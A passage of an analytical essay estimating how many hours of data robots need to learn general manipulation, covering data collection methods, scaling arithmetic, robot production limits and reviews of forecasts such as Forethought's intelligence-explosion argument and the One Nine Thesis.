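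Causo's five-minute figure is based on an argument about what robots can learn from video, not on an acceptance rate. He argues that sight mostly helps a robot locate an object, approach it and check whether the job is finished, and that the rest depends on pressure. He has a point about pressure, but five minutes is probably too pessimistic. In NVIDIA's tests of its GR00T 2 model on 72 tasks, average progress rose from 50% without head-camera video to 70% with more than 400,000 hours of it. The model also trained on gripper and robot data, so it didn't have to learn everything from the video.

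The lack of force data matters for a large share of everyday work. Maniformer judged that 18.5% of its robot hours involved tasks that clearly require the robot to yield on contact, such as opening doors or carrying a box with two hands. Another 38.7% involved tasks that would benefit from yielding, including folding and pressing. Mecka AI is developing gloves and helmets with sensors that measure grip force, but the sensors add to the cost and may make people less willing to wear the gear for a whole shift. Human Archive already pays people more to wear less comfortable gear.

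Demand is rising quickly despite these gaps. Encord, which manages training data for robotics companies, says that requests have grown about tenfold in a year, and that customers who used to order 1,000 labelled hours now ask for 10,000 or 100,000. But the variety of cheap data may not grow as fast. Micro1 collects 40 hours per person per month, close to the 10 hours a week it requires, so it will probably grow by recruiting more households, which would add more variety than longer recordings from the same kitchens.

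### Robots that collect data while they work

A robot in commercial use can record data without a trainer, and the customer covers most of the cost. The clearest published example is Ambi Robotics, which has 22 years of parcel-sorting data. That is about 193,000 hours, nearly as many as in Maniformer's robot collection. Goldberg (2025) says in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* that the machines recorded the data over four years while sorting more than 100 million packages.

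Maniformer's hours span 20,253 task records, whereas Ambi's cover package sorting, in which the parcels vary but the task and surroundings hardly do. Ambi's totals imply about 520 packages an hour. A machine drops a few of those, so each hour adds a handful of failures to learn from and hundreds of successes much like earlier ones. These data are excellent for sorting packages and also helped Ambi move on to stacking them, but they include no handling of cutlery or laundry.

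Fleets that do more varied work would be far more useful, but hardly any exist. Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* notes that very few AI-controlled robots do anything resembling real work, although Physical Intelligence is trying this in a chocolate factory. The cheapest source of varied data would be robots already working for many customers, but a robot probably needs a lot of such data before anyone will buy it, which is the chicken-and-egg problem that Skild's Deepak Pathak described.

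Companies are trying to break this circle in several ways. Ambi started with a job narrow enough to automate with the data and engineering it had. 1X Technologies wants to place robots in homes with people partly controlling them remotely, so that a robot can be useful before its policy is good enough. China's training centres buy robots specifically to collect data, which keeps manufacturers in business while other demand develops. Pertsch expects the cost of robot data to fall rapidly once the robots' work pays for the recording, but all of these approaches need funding until then.

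### How many robots could factories build?

If robots did become useful, manufacturing would limit the fleet next. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research organization Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Bernstein's count of more than 20,000 shipments in China alone is higher, perhaps because it defines a humanoid differently. Denain and Rivière aren't confident the trend will continue, since most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

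The component in shortest supply is the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. If humanoid makers used the world's entire current supply of the scarcest types, they could build about 500,000 robots a year. New factories would take 6 to 9 months in China with unlimited funding, and at least two years in most Western countries.

For 2030, Denain and Rivière consider a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. These figures assume that robots capable of most manual work appear and demand surges at the end of 2027. They therefore limit how fast a fleet could grow after Pathak's problem is solved, but don't predict when that will happen. Production also depends on how dexterous the hands are. If other makers followed Tesla's current design, which has about 50 actuators in each hand, the number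 of reducers per robot could triple or more.

Teleoperation is far from these limits. Factories make about 570,000 robotic arms a year, and 1,000 two-armed stations would need 2,000 of them, or 0.35% of a year's output. Finding and paying the 1,500 trainers would be much harder than getting the arms.

Half a million humanoids working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, could record a billion hours of data annually while doing their jobs, nearly 2,000 times what the 1,000 teleoperated robots would yield. The share worth keeping would depend on how varied the jobs were.

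## Turning required hours into dates

Dividing the missing hours by a collection rate gives the waiting time only if the rate stays the same. Collectors are trying to raise it, and steady growth can shorten a wait of many centuries to about a decade.

### The waiting-time formula

Let G be the gap, which is the hours required minus the hours already recorded. Let r be the present rate in hours per year, and let g be its continuous growth rate, so that after t years people record at a rate of r × e^(gt). Adding up everything they record over those t years gives

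new hours = (r/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Setting this equal to G and solving for t gives the waiting time:

t = ln(1 + gG/r) / g

With no growth, the wait is G/r. A rate that doubles every year has g = ln 2 ≈ 0.693, and one that triples has g = ln 3 ≈ 1.099.

Goldberg's 100,000 years of data come to about 877 million hours. In November 2025 Generalist had 270,000 hours and was adding 10,000 a week, or about 520,000 a year. If one company had to close the whole gap, and if its wearable-device hours were as good as any others, the wait would be:

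| Growth in the collection rate | Wait from November 2025 | Date | Hours per year by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | about 1,700 years | around 3710 | 520,000 |
| doubles every year | 10.2 years | early 2036 | 610 million |
| triples every year | 6.8 years | autumn 2032 | 960 million |

Growth also makes the date much less sensitive to the size of the target. If the rate doubles every year, a target ten times larger adds 3.3 years, whereas at a constant rate it adds about 15,000 years. So a forecaster who is confident about growth can be very wrong about the data requirement and still get roughly the right decade.

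Such a forecast would be hard to check along the way, because with yearly doubling, collectors would record about half of all the hours in the final year. Five years in, they would have less than 3% of the total, and a small slowdown after that would reduce the final total by more hours than they had recorded in those five years.

### How long the growth could last

We can't tell from Generalist's published totals how fast its collection rate is growing. If the rate had been doubling every year from November 2025, the total would have reached 521,000 hours five months later. If it had been tripling, the total would have reached 545,000. The company reported only that it had over half a million hours, which is consistent with both.

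People with cameras could supply the hours in the table. Micro1's contributors record about 40 hours a month, so recording 610 million hours a year would take about 1.3 million people at that pace, roughly twice as many as JD.com hopes to recruit. At Chinese market prices of 100 to 300 yuan an hour, the full 877 million hours would cost between $12 billion and $38 billion, with half of that spent in the final year. A few large companies could afford this if they expected it to lead to general-purpose robots.

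Collecting the hours with robots would be harder. At the Wuhan centre's output per robot, 610 million hours a year would need about 1.1 million machines. Denain and Rivière found that in six wartime surges in factory production, yearly output grew by factors ranging from 1.3 for small drones after the invasion of Ukraine to 4.65 for American synthetic rubber in the Second World War. The rubber programme built an industry from almost nothing in four years. Tripling every year for nearly seven years, which amounts to about 1,850-fold growth, would require rapid growth for longer than the rubber programme lasted.

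Along with money and machines, the need for variety limits data collection. The formula counts each new hour as equal to the last, so collectors would have to find new homes, objects and jobs as fast as they add hours.

### A thousand tasks like placing a mouse

The single-task result gives a much smaller target. At the recording speed in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, reaching a score of 0.99 at placing a mouse on a pad would take about 370 hours of labour. Reaching that score on 1,000 equally difficult tasks would take 370,000 hours if learning one task didn't help with any other.

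This unpublished estimate is the reference's own illustration, and 1,000 is only a round number for the jobs a household or workshop might want done. The estimate also counts all the labour as recorded time. If each demonstration lasted six seconds, like those for Generalist's GEN-1.5, the recordings would total only about 100 hours per task.

Some learning should carry over from task to task. Suppose that, after the first task, a fixed share of what each new task requires is already covered by data from the others:

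| Share already covered | Hours for 1,000 tasks | A collector that has recorded as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 370,000 | Generalist, by April 2026 |
| 50% | 185,000 | Generalist, by November 2025 |
| 90% | 37,000 | Scale AI, during 2025 |
| 99% | 4,100 | Physical Intelligence, by 2025 |

Experiments show that sharing happens, but not which row is right. *ZimaBlue*, a policy built on a video-generating model, succeeded in 36.1% of real-robot tests without task-specific training when it had learned only from the target robot's data. With more than 120,000 hours of video of people and robots at work, it succeeded in 77.8%. To convert that gain into a percentage of sharing, someone would have to measure how much more target-robot data produces the same gain.

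Even the top row is not a safe upper limit. Training data can conflict, as they did for the robot that got worse at bagging groceries, and a network can be too small to learn a thousand skills.

### Which inputs move the date most

The version with no sharing requires about 100,000 more hours than Generalist had in November 2025. At 520,000 hours a year, recording them would take ten weeks. Each row of the table changes one assumption, and the rows are ordered from the longest delay to the shortest.

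| Change | Hours required | Wait at a constant rate | Wait if the rate doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 0.01 on the score shortfall | no amount is enough | forever | forever |
| Exponent of 0.35 instead of 0.683 | 69 million | about 130 years | 6.5 years |
| Floor of 0.009 | 11 million | 20 years | 3.9 years |
| Target score of 0.999 instead of 0.99 | 11 million | 20 years | 3.9 years |
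| Five usable minutes in each recorded hour | 4.5 million | 8 years | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 tasks instead of 1,000 | 3.7 million | 6.6 years | 2.5 years |
| None of these | 370,000 | 10 weeks | 9 weeks |

The exponent of 0.35 is the lower end of the 95% interval around the mouse-placing fit. At the upper end, 1.02, the requirement falls to about 60,000 hours, which Generalist had long since passed. A target score of 0.9 takes about 13,000 hours, so the hours collected can pass the estimate for a decent robot before they come close to the estimate for a reliable one.

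The order depends partly on how much each input changes, but reliability needs more data than variety even when both change by a factor of ten. Cutting the score shortfall tenfold takes 29 times as much data at this exponent, while covering ten times as many tasks takes ten times as much, or less if the tasks have anything in common.

Growth hardly matters in the bottom row, because ten weeks is too short for compounding to have much effect. In the other rows with a finite requirement, growth matters more as the gap widens, and for the exponent of 0.35 it matters more than any other single change. Growth doesn't help when the floor is above the target.

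Changing one input at a time also understates their combined effect, because the effects multiply. At a constant rate, a floor of 0.005, 10,000 tasks and a usable share of one half would separately cause waits of 1.5, 6.6 and 0.9 years. None of these assumptions is extreme, but together they require about 21 million hours. The wait would then be 39 years at a constant rate, or 4.8 years if the rate doubled yearly.

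### What robots could do once someone had the hours

Taken literally, the 370,000-hour estimate gives a date in late January 2026. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot capabilities for Epoch AI, came out about two weeks later. It collects public evidence on robots' reliability, speed and cost in fourteen tasks, and on whether they could do those tasks with new objects or in new places. Eleven of the tasks involve manipulation.

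| Rating | Manipulation tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial production | picking and placing varied items in warehouses |
| Validated in the laboratory | sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits even in the laboratory | connecting cables inside a computer, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Early research | assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |

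Rivière and Denain call transfer to new objects, places and tasks the main bottleneck, and say that developers rarely demonstrate it. In most demonstrations, the robot had been trained for that task in a specific setting. For instance, a Physical Intelligence robot turned a key in a lockbox and in a door, but no demonstration showed it opening a lock it hadn't trained on.

Laundry and tidying are the exceptions. Physical Intelligence's robots folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home and tidied bedrooms that were not in their training data, though often not on the first try. The review still leaves open whether robots could handle unfamiliar appliances, or a dishwasher that is nearly full instead of nearly empty.

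Robots in later tests, with more data, also performed well below what the estimate implies. The robotics company LiberAI (2026) trained its Liber-0 model on more than 2.2 million hours of human experience, six times the estimate. The robot then made ten attempts at each of 60 tasks for which it had no demonstrations. It succeeded in 36.0% of attempts overall, with rates of 63.5% for picking and placing, 34.0% for other manipulation, and 10.5% for the hardest group of tasks. In *LocoManiLab* (2026), a comparison of twelve policies for humanoid robots, the best policy on unseen tasks succeeded 25.2% of the time, compared with 80.2% on tasks it had seen. In unseen scenes, no policy averaged more than 15.5%.

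These results rule out the idea that 370,000 hours of any kind of manipulation data should be enough. They don't directly contradict the estimate, because it covers 1,000 tasks that are all in the training data, and many of the tests used tasks that were not. Nobody has recorded 1,000 tasks in 1,191 places each and trained one policy on the result.

The least plausible assumption seems to be that collectors spread the hours as the estimate requires. Generalist describes its recordings as covering millions of activities. Half a million hours spread over even one million activities is half an hour each, while the estimate requires 370 hours per task. Many of those activities must overlap, so the real shortfall is smaller, but few tasks are likely to have been recorded in a thousand different kitchens or workshops.

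The estimate also scales up from an easy task, placing a computer mouse. Rivière and Denain note that a DeepMind robot learning to lace shoes succeeded 70% of the time on an easy version after 2,000 demonstrations, and 40% of the time on a messy version after 3,000. Lin's team reached about 90% on single tasks in new places with 1,600 demonstrations. If the average household job is closer in difficulty to lacing shoes than to placing a mouse, 370 hours per task is far too low.

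Some hours of data are also more useful than others. In a controlled comparison by LiberAI, pretraining on 10,000 hours of recordings from sensor gloves produced better robots than pretraining on 2 million hours of human video from the web. On that test, an hour with the gloves was worth more than 200 hours of web video, though this is the company's claim about its own gloves.

The single-task part of the estimate has held up better. In July 2026 the robotics company Sunday reported, in Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), that its robot folded laundry successfully in 778 of 785 attempts, or 99.1%, in homes it had never seen, without any data from those homes. Sunday's pretraining data came from people wearing sensors, and the company measured what they contributed by giving each version of the model the same post-training:

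| Share of the pretraining data | Success in familiar settings | Success in unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| none | 96% | 14% |
| 12% | 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% |
| all | 100% | 100% |

Each rate comes from 50 trials, too few to settle the last few percentage points but enough to show that the rise from 14% to 90% is real. Broad data let a skill that had worked only where the robot had practised work elsewhere too. Reaching 0.99 on one task in unfamiliar homes therefore seems attainable, and most of the doubt is about multiplying by a thousand.

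### If the requirement keeps falling

So far the target has stayed fixed while the hours pile up. Sample efficiency is how little data a learning method needs to reach a given performance, and if it improves, the target comes down to meet the hours. Suppose the requirement H shrinks at a continuous rate h. For a large gap, the waiting time becomes roughly

t ≈ ln(gH/r) / (g + h)

In the approximation, improvement in the methods shortens the wait as much as equally fast growth in the collection rate. Meeting Goldberg's requirement of 877 million hours would take 10.2 years if the rate doubled every year, and 5.1 years if the requirement also halved every year. The approximation doesn't apply if the rate never grows, but solving year by year gives about 7.7 years if the requirement halves every year, compared with 1,700 years if it stays fixed.

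Reports of better sample efficiency are common. Sunday found that pretraining on a carefully chosen eighth of its data gave 75.6% success, compared with 64.1% for a random half, which was four times as much data. In LiberAI's tests on eight tasks, training on a quarter of the robot demonstrations plus a full set of glove recordings gave a slightly higher score than training on all of the robot demonstrations alone (75.6 against 72.8). *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes DreamZero, a policy that predicts video and actions together. DreamZero adapted to a new robot with 30 minutes of unstructured play data, and generalized more than twice as well to new tasks and places as leading policies built on vision-language models.

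Gains like these may not carry over to a different test. On the simulated tabletop tasks in *X2Real* (2026), DreamZero succeeded in 4.85% of attempts even under familiar conditions, although it often completed part of a task. *X2Real* also tested its own team's competing model, which succeeded in 53.9% of attempts under familiar conditions and 34.3% under unfamiliar ones.

The largest reductions in robot data come from methods that use no demonstrations. Apple's *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* gave general-purpose AI models control of a robot arm in a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 35.2% of the time and the later Opus 5.5 succeeded 82.8% of the time, with the same control software and no robot training. On 42 two-armed tasks, the agent at first succeeded 26.4% of the time. After practising each task and keeping notes and code from its attempts,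 it reached 84.1% on new layouts. When it instead attempted each task once, in turn, and carried its notes forward, it reached 57.6%.

These results don't give a value for h. Each one is a single improvement on one group's tests. To estimate a yearly rate, researchers would have to repeat the same test over several years and change only the learning method. Assuming that the requirement halves every year is therefore a guess, and so is assuming that it stays constant.

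### Forethought's four months

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) considers the extreme case of falling data requirements. The essay is from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and covers real-world work in general, including manual work.

Under this argument, today's methods would need millions of recordings of every job, but AI systems would first take over AI research and improve their own software very quickly inside data centres, in a "software intelligence explosion". One result would be a learning method at least as sample-efficient as a human. Companies would then need only about as much data on each job as a person learns from. If 1,000 people in each job wore head cameras and recorded their screens, four months would yield about 300 years of experience for each job.

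Forethought argues that a method invented on digital tasks should work on physical ones, because a training procedure can transfer even when a trained network doesn't. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero procedure has trained networks to play both games. The Transformer, the network design behind language models, was first used for text and now also handles images, sound and robot control. The human ability to learn evolved among hunters, yet people now use it to learn string theory. AI companies would have an advantage over evolution, because they could test whether a method transferred and revise it if it didn't.

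The arithmetic is correct. A thousand people working for four months put in 333 years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 667,000 hours for one job, more than Generalist had reported for all its activities by April 2026. A thousand jobs would require a million people and produce 667 million hours, about three quarters of Goldberg's total. This would take only four months because so many people would record at once, at a combined rate nearly 4,000 times Generalist's. If a newcomer needs three years to become good at a job, the recordings for that job contain over 100 times as much experience, so the method could learn far less efficiently than a person and still succeed.

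The best objection is that head-camera video doesn't record the forces involved. A person who had watched 300 years of joinery but never held a tool would still have to practise, and so would a robot. Practice happens in real time on real machines, and the four months don't include time to practise or to build the machines. The objection is weaker if the new method can learn to handle contact from good simulations or, as people often do, from a few hours of trying.

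The examples of transfer also don't fully support the argument. Transformers worked when they were moved from text to robots, but they still needed a lot of data. Forethought could fairly reply that an inefficient method stayed inefficient, so an efficient one should stay efficient. That may be true, but it can't be tested yet because no artificial method learns from data as efficiently as humans do.

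Forethought is frank about several other weak points:

- It is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training language models has improved over time, so the essay also relies on learning within a model's working memory, artificial data and entirely new approaches.
- Some software advances may only pay off with more computing power, which could prevent the explosion altogether.
- Firms may refuse to hand over recordings of the skills that set them apart. Forethought expects exclusive deals and competition to overcome this in most industries.
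- Skills that belong to one particular role would take longer, because the AI would have to shadow the one person who has them.

The essay's guess is that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. It gives no date for the explosion, and it says that a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, which has to happen first. So the essay doesn't provide a date for a manipulation policy, though it gives a good reason not to extrapolate today's data requirements past an explosion that would change how machines learn.

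### The One Nine Thesis

In the early-2026 essay *The One Nine Thesis*, Rintamaki wrote that by the end of 2026 robots could manipulate objects at human speed, with at least 90% (one nine) "general-purpose reliability" in the real world. He called the claim very provocative and admitted that the tests available to check it were primitive.

His main reason was that robotics has many separate things to scale: simulation, internet video, head-camera recordings, teleoperation, data from working robots, and the computing time a model spends before it acts. The robot company 1X had just shown new behaviour with only 900 hours of head-camera video and 70 hours of teleoperation. He thought developers could increase some of these inputs more than a hundredfold within the year.

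By contrast, he considered paying people to teleoperate robots a doomed strategy on its own. Robots should need more data than language models because no two red plastic cups have quite the same wear and lighting, whereas a word is always the same token. Good data cost $40 to $60 an hour. At those prices, Goldberg's 877 million hours would cost $35 billion to $53 billion, which supports his view. But 370,000 hours would cost only $15 million to $22 million, so whether teleoperation is doomed depends on how many hours are needed, which nobody knows.

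By November 2026, different robots had met different parts of the prediction.

| System | Success | Range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's agent, in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* | 96% | 12 real tasks, no training on any of them | 280 seconds per success |
| GEN-1, from Generalist | 99% | selected simple tasks, about an hour of robot data for each | 12 seconds to fold a box |
| ACT-2, from Sunday | 99.1% | laundry folding in unseen homes | about 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment |

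None of them combines all three. Apple's agent comes closest on generality, but it took an average of 94 seconds to put a Rubik's cube to the left of a bowl, and spent 72 of those seconds reasoning. Apple also chose the twelve tasks itself. Its agent first scored 26.4% on a broader set of 42 simulated two-armed tasks. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that ranked first on the public leaderboard for those tasks, with 57.7%. Liber-0's 36% on untrained tasks is even further from 90%. With a few weeks left in the year, the prediction looks very likely to fail.

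The strongest objection to Rintamaki's reasoning is that some of the inputs grew as he expected, but general reliability did not follow. A hundred times 1X's 900 hours of head-camera video is 90,000 hours, and NVIDIA has since announced a million. Scaling many inputs does not guarantee that they fill one another's gaps. If they all lack touch data or unusual situations, more of each will leave the same tasks unsolved.

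He deserves credit for including the computing time a model spends before acting, which brought Apple's agent closest to the 90%. In October, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) described GPT-6 Astra painting the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, impressively well after five rounds. But this method gains reliability by taking longer, which works against the other half of the prediction. Apple cites estimates that the cost of a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold a year. If the agent's reasoning time fell as quickly, its average successful attempt would take about 90 seconds by late 2027, including 69 seconds of arm movement.
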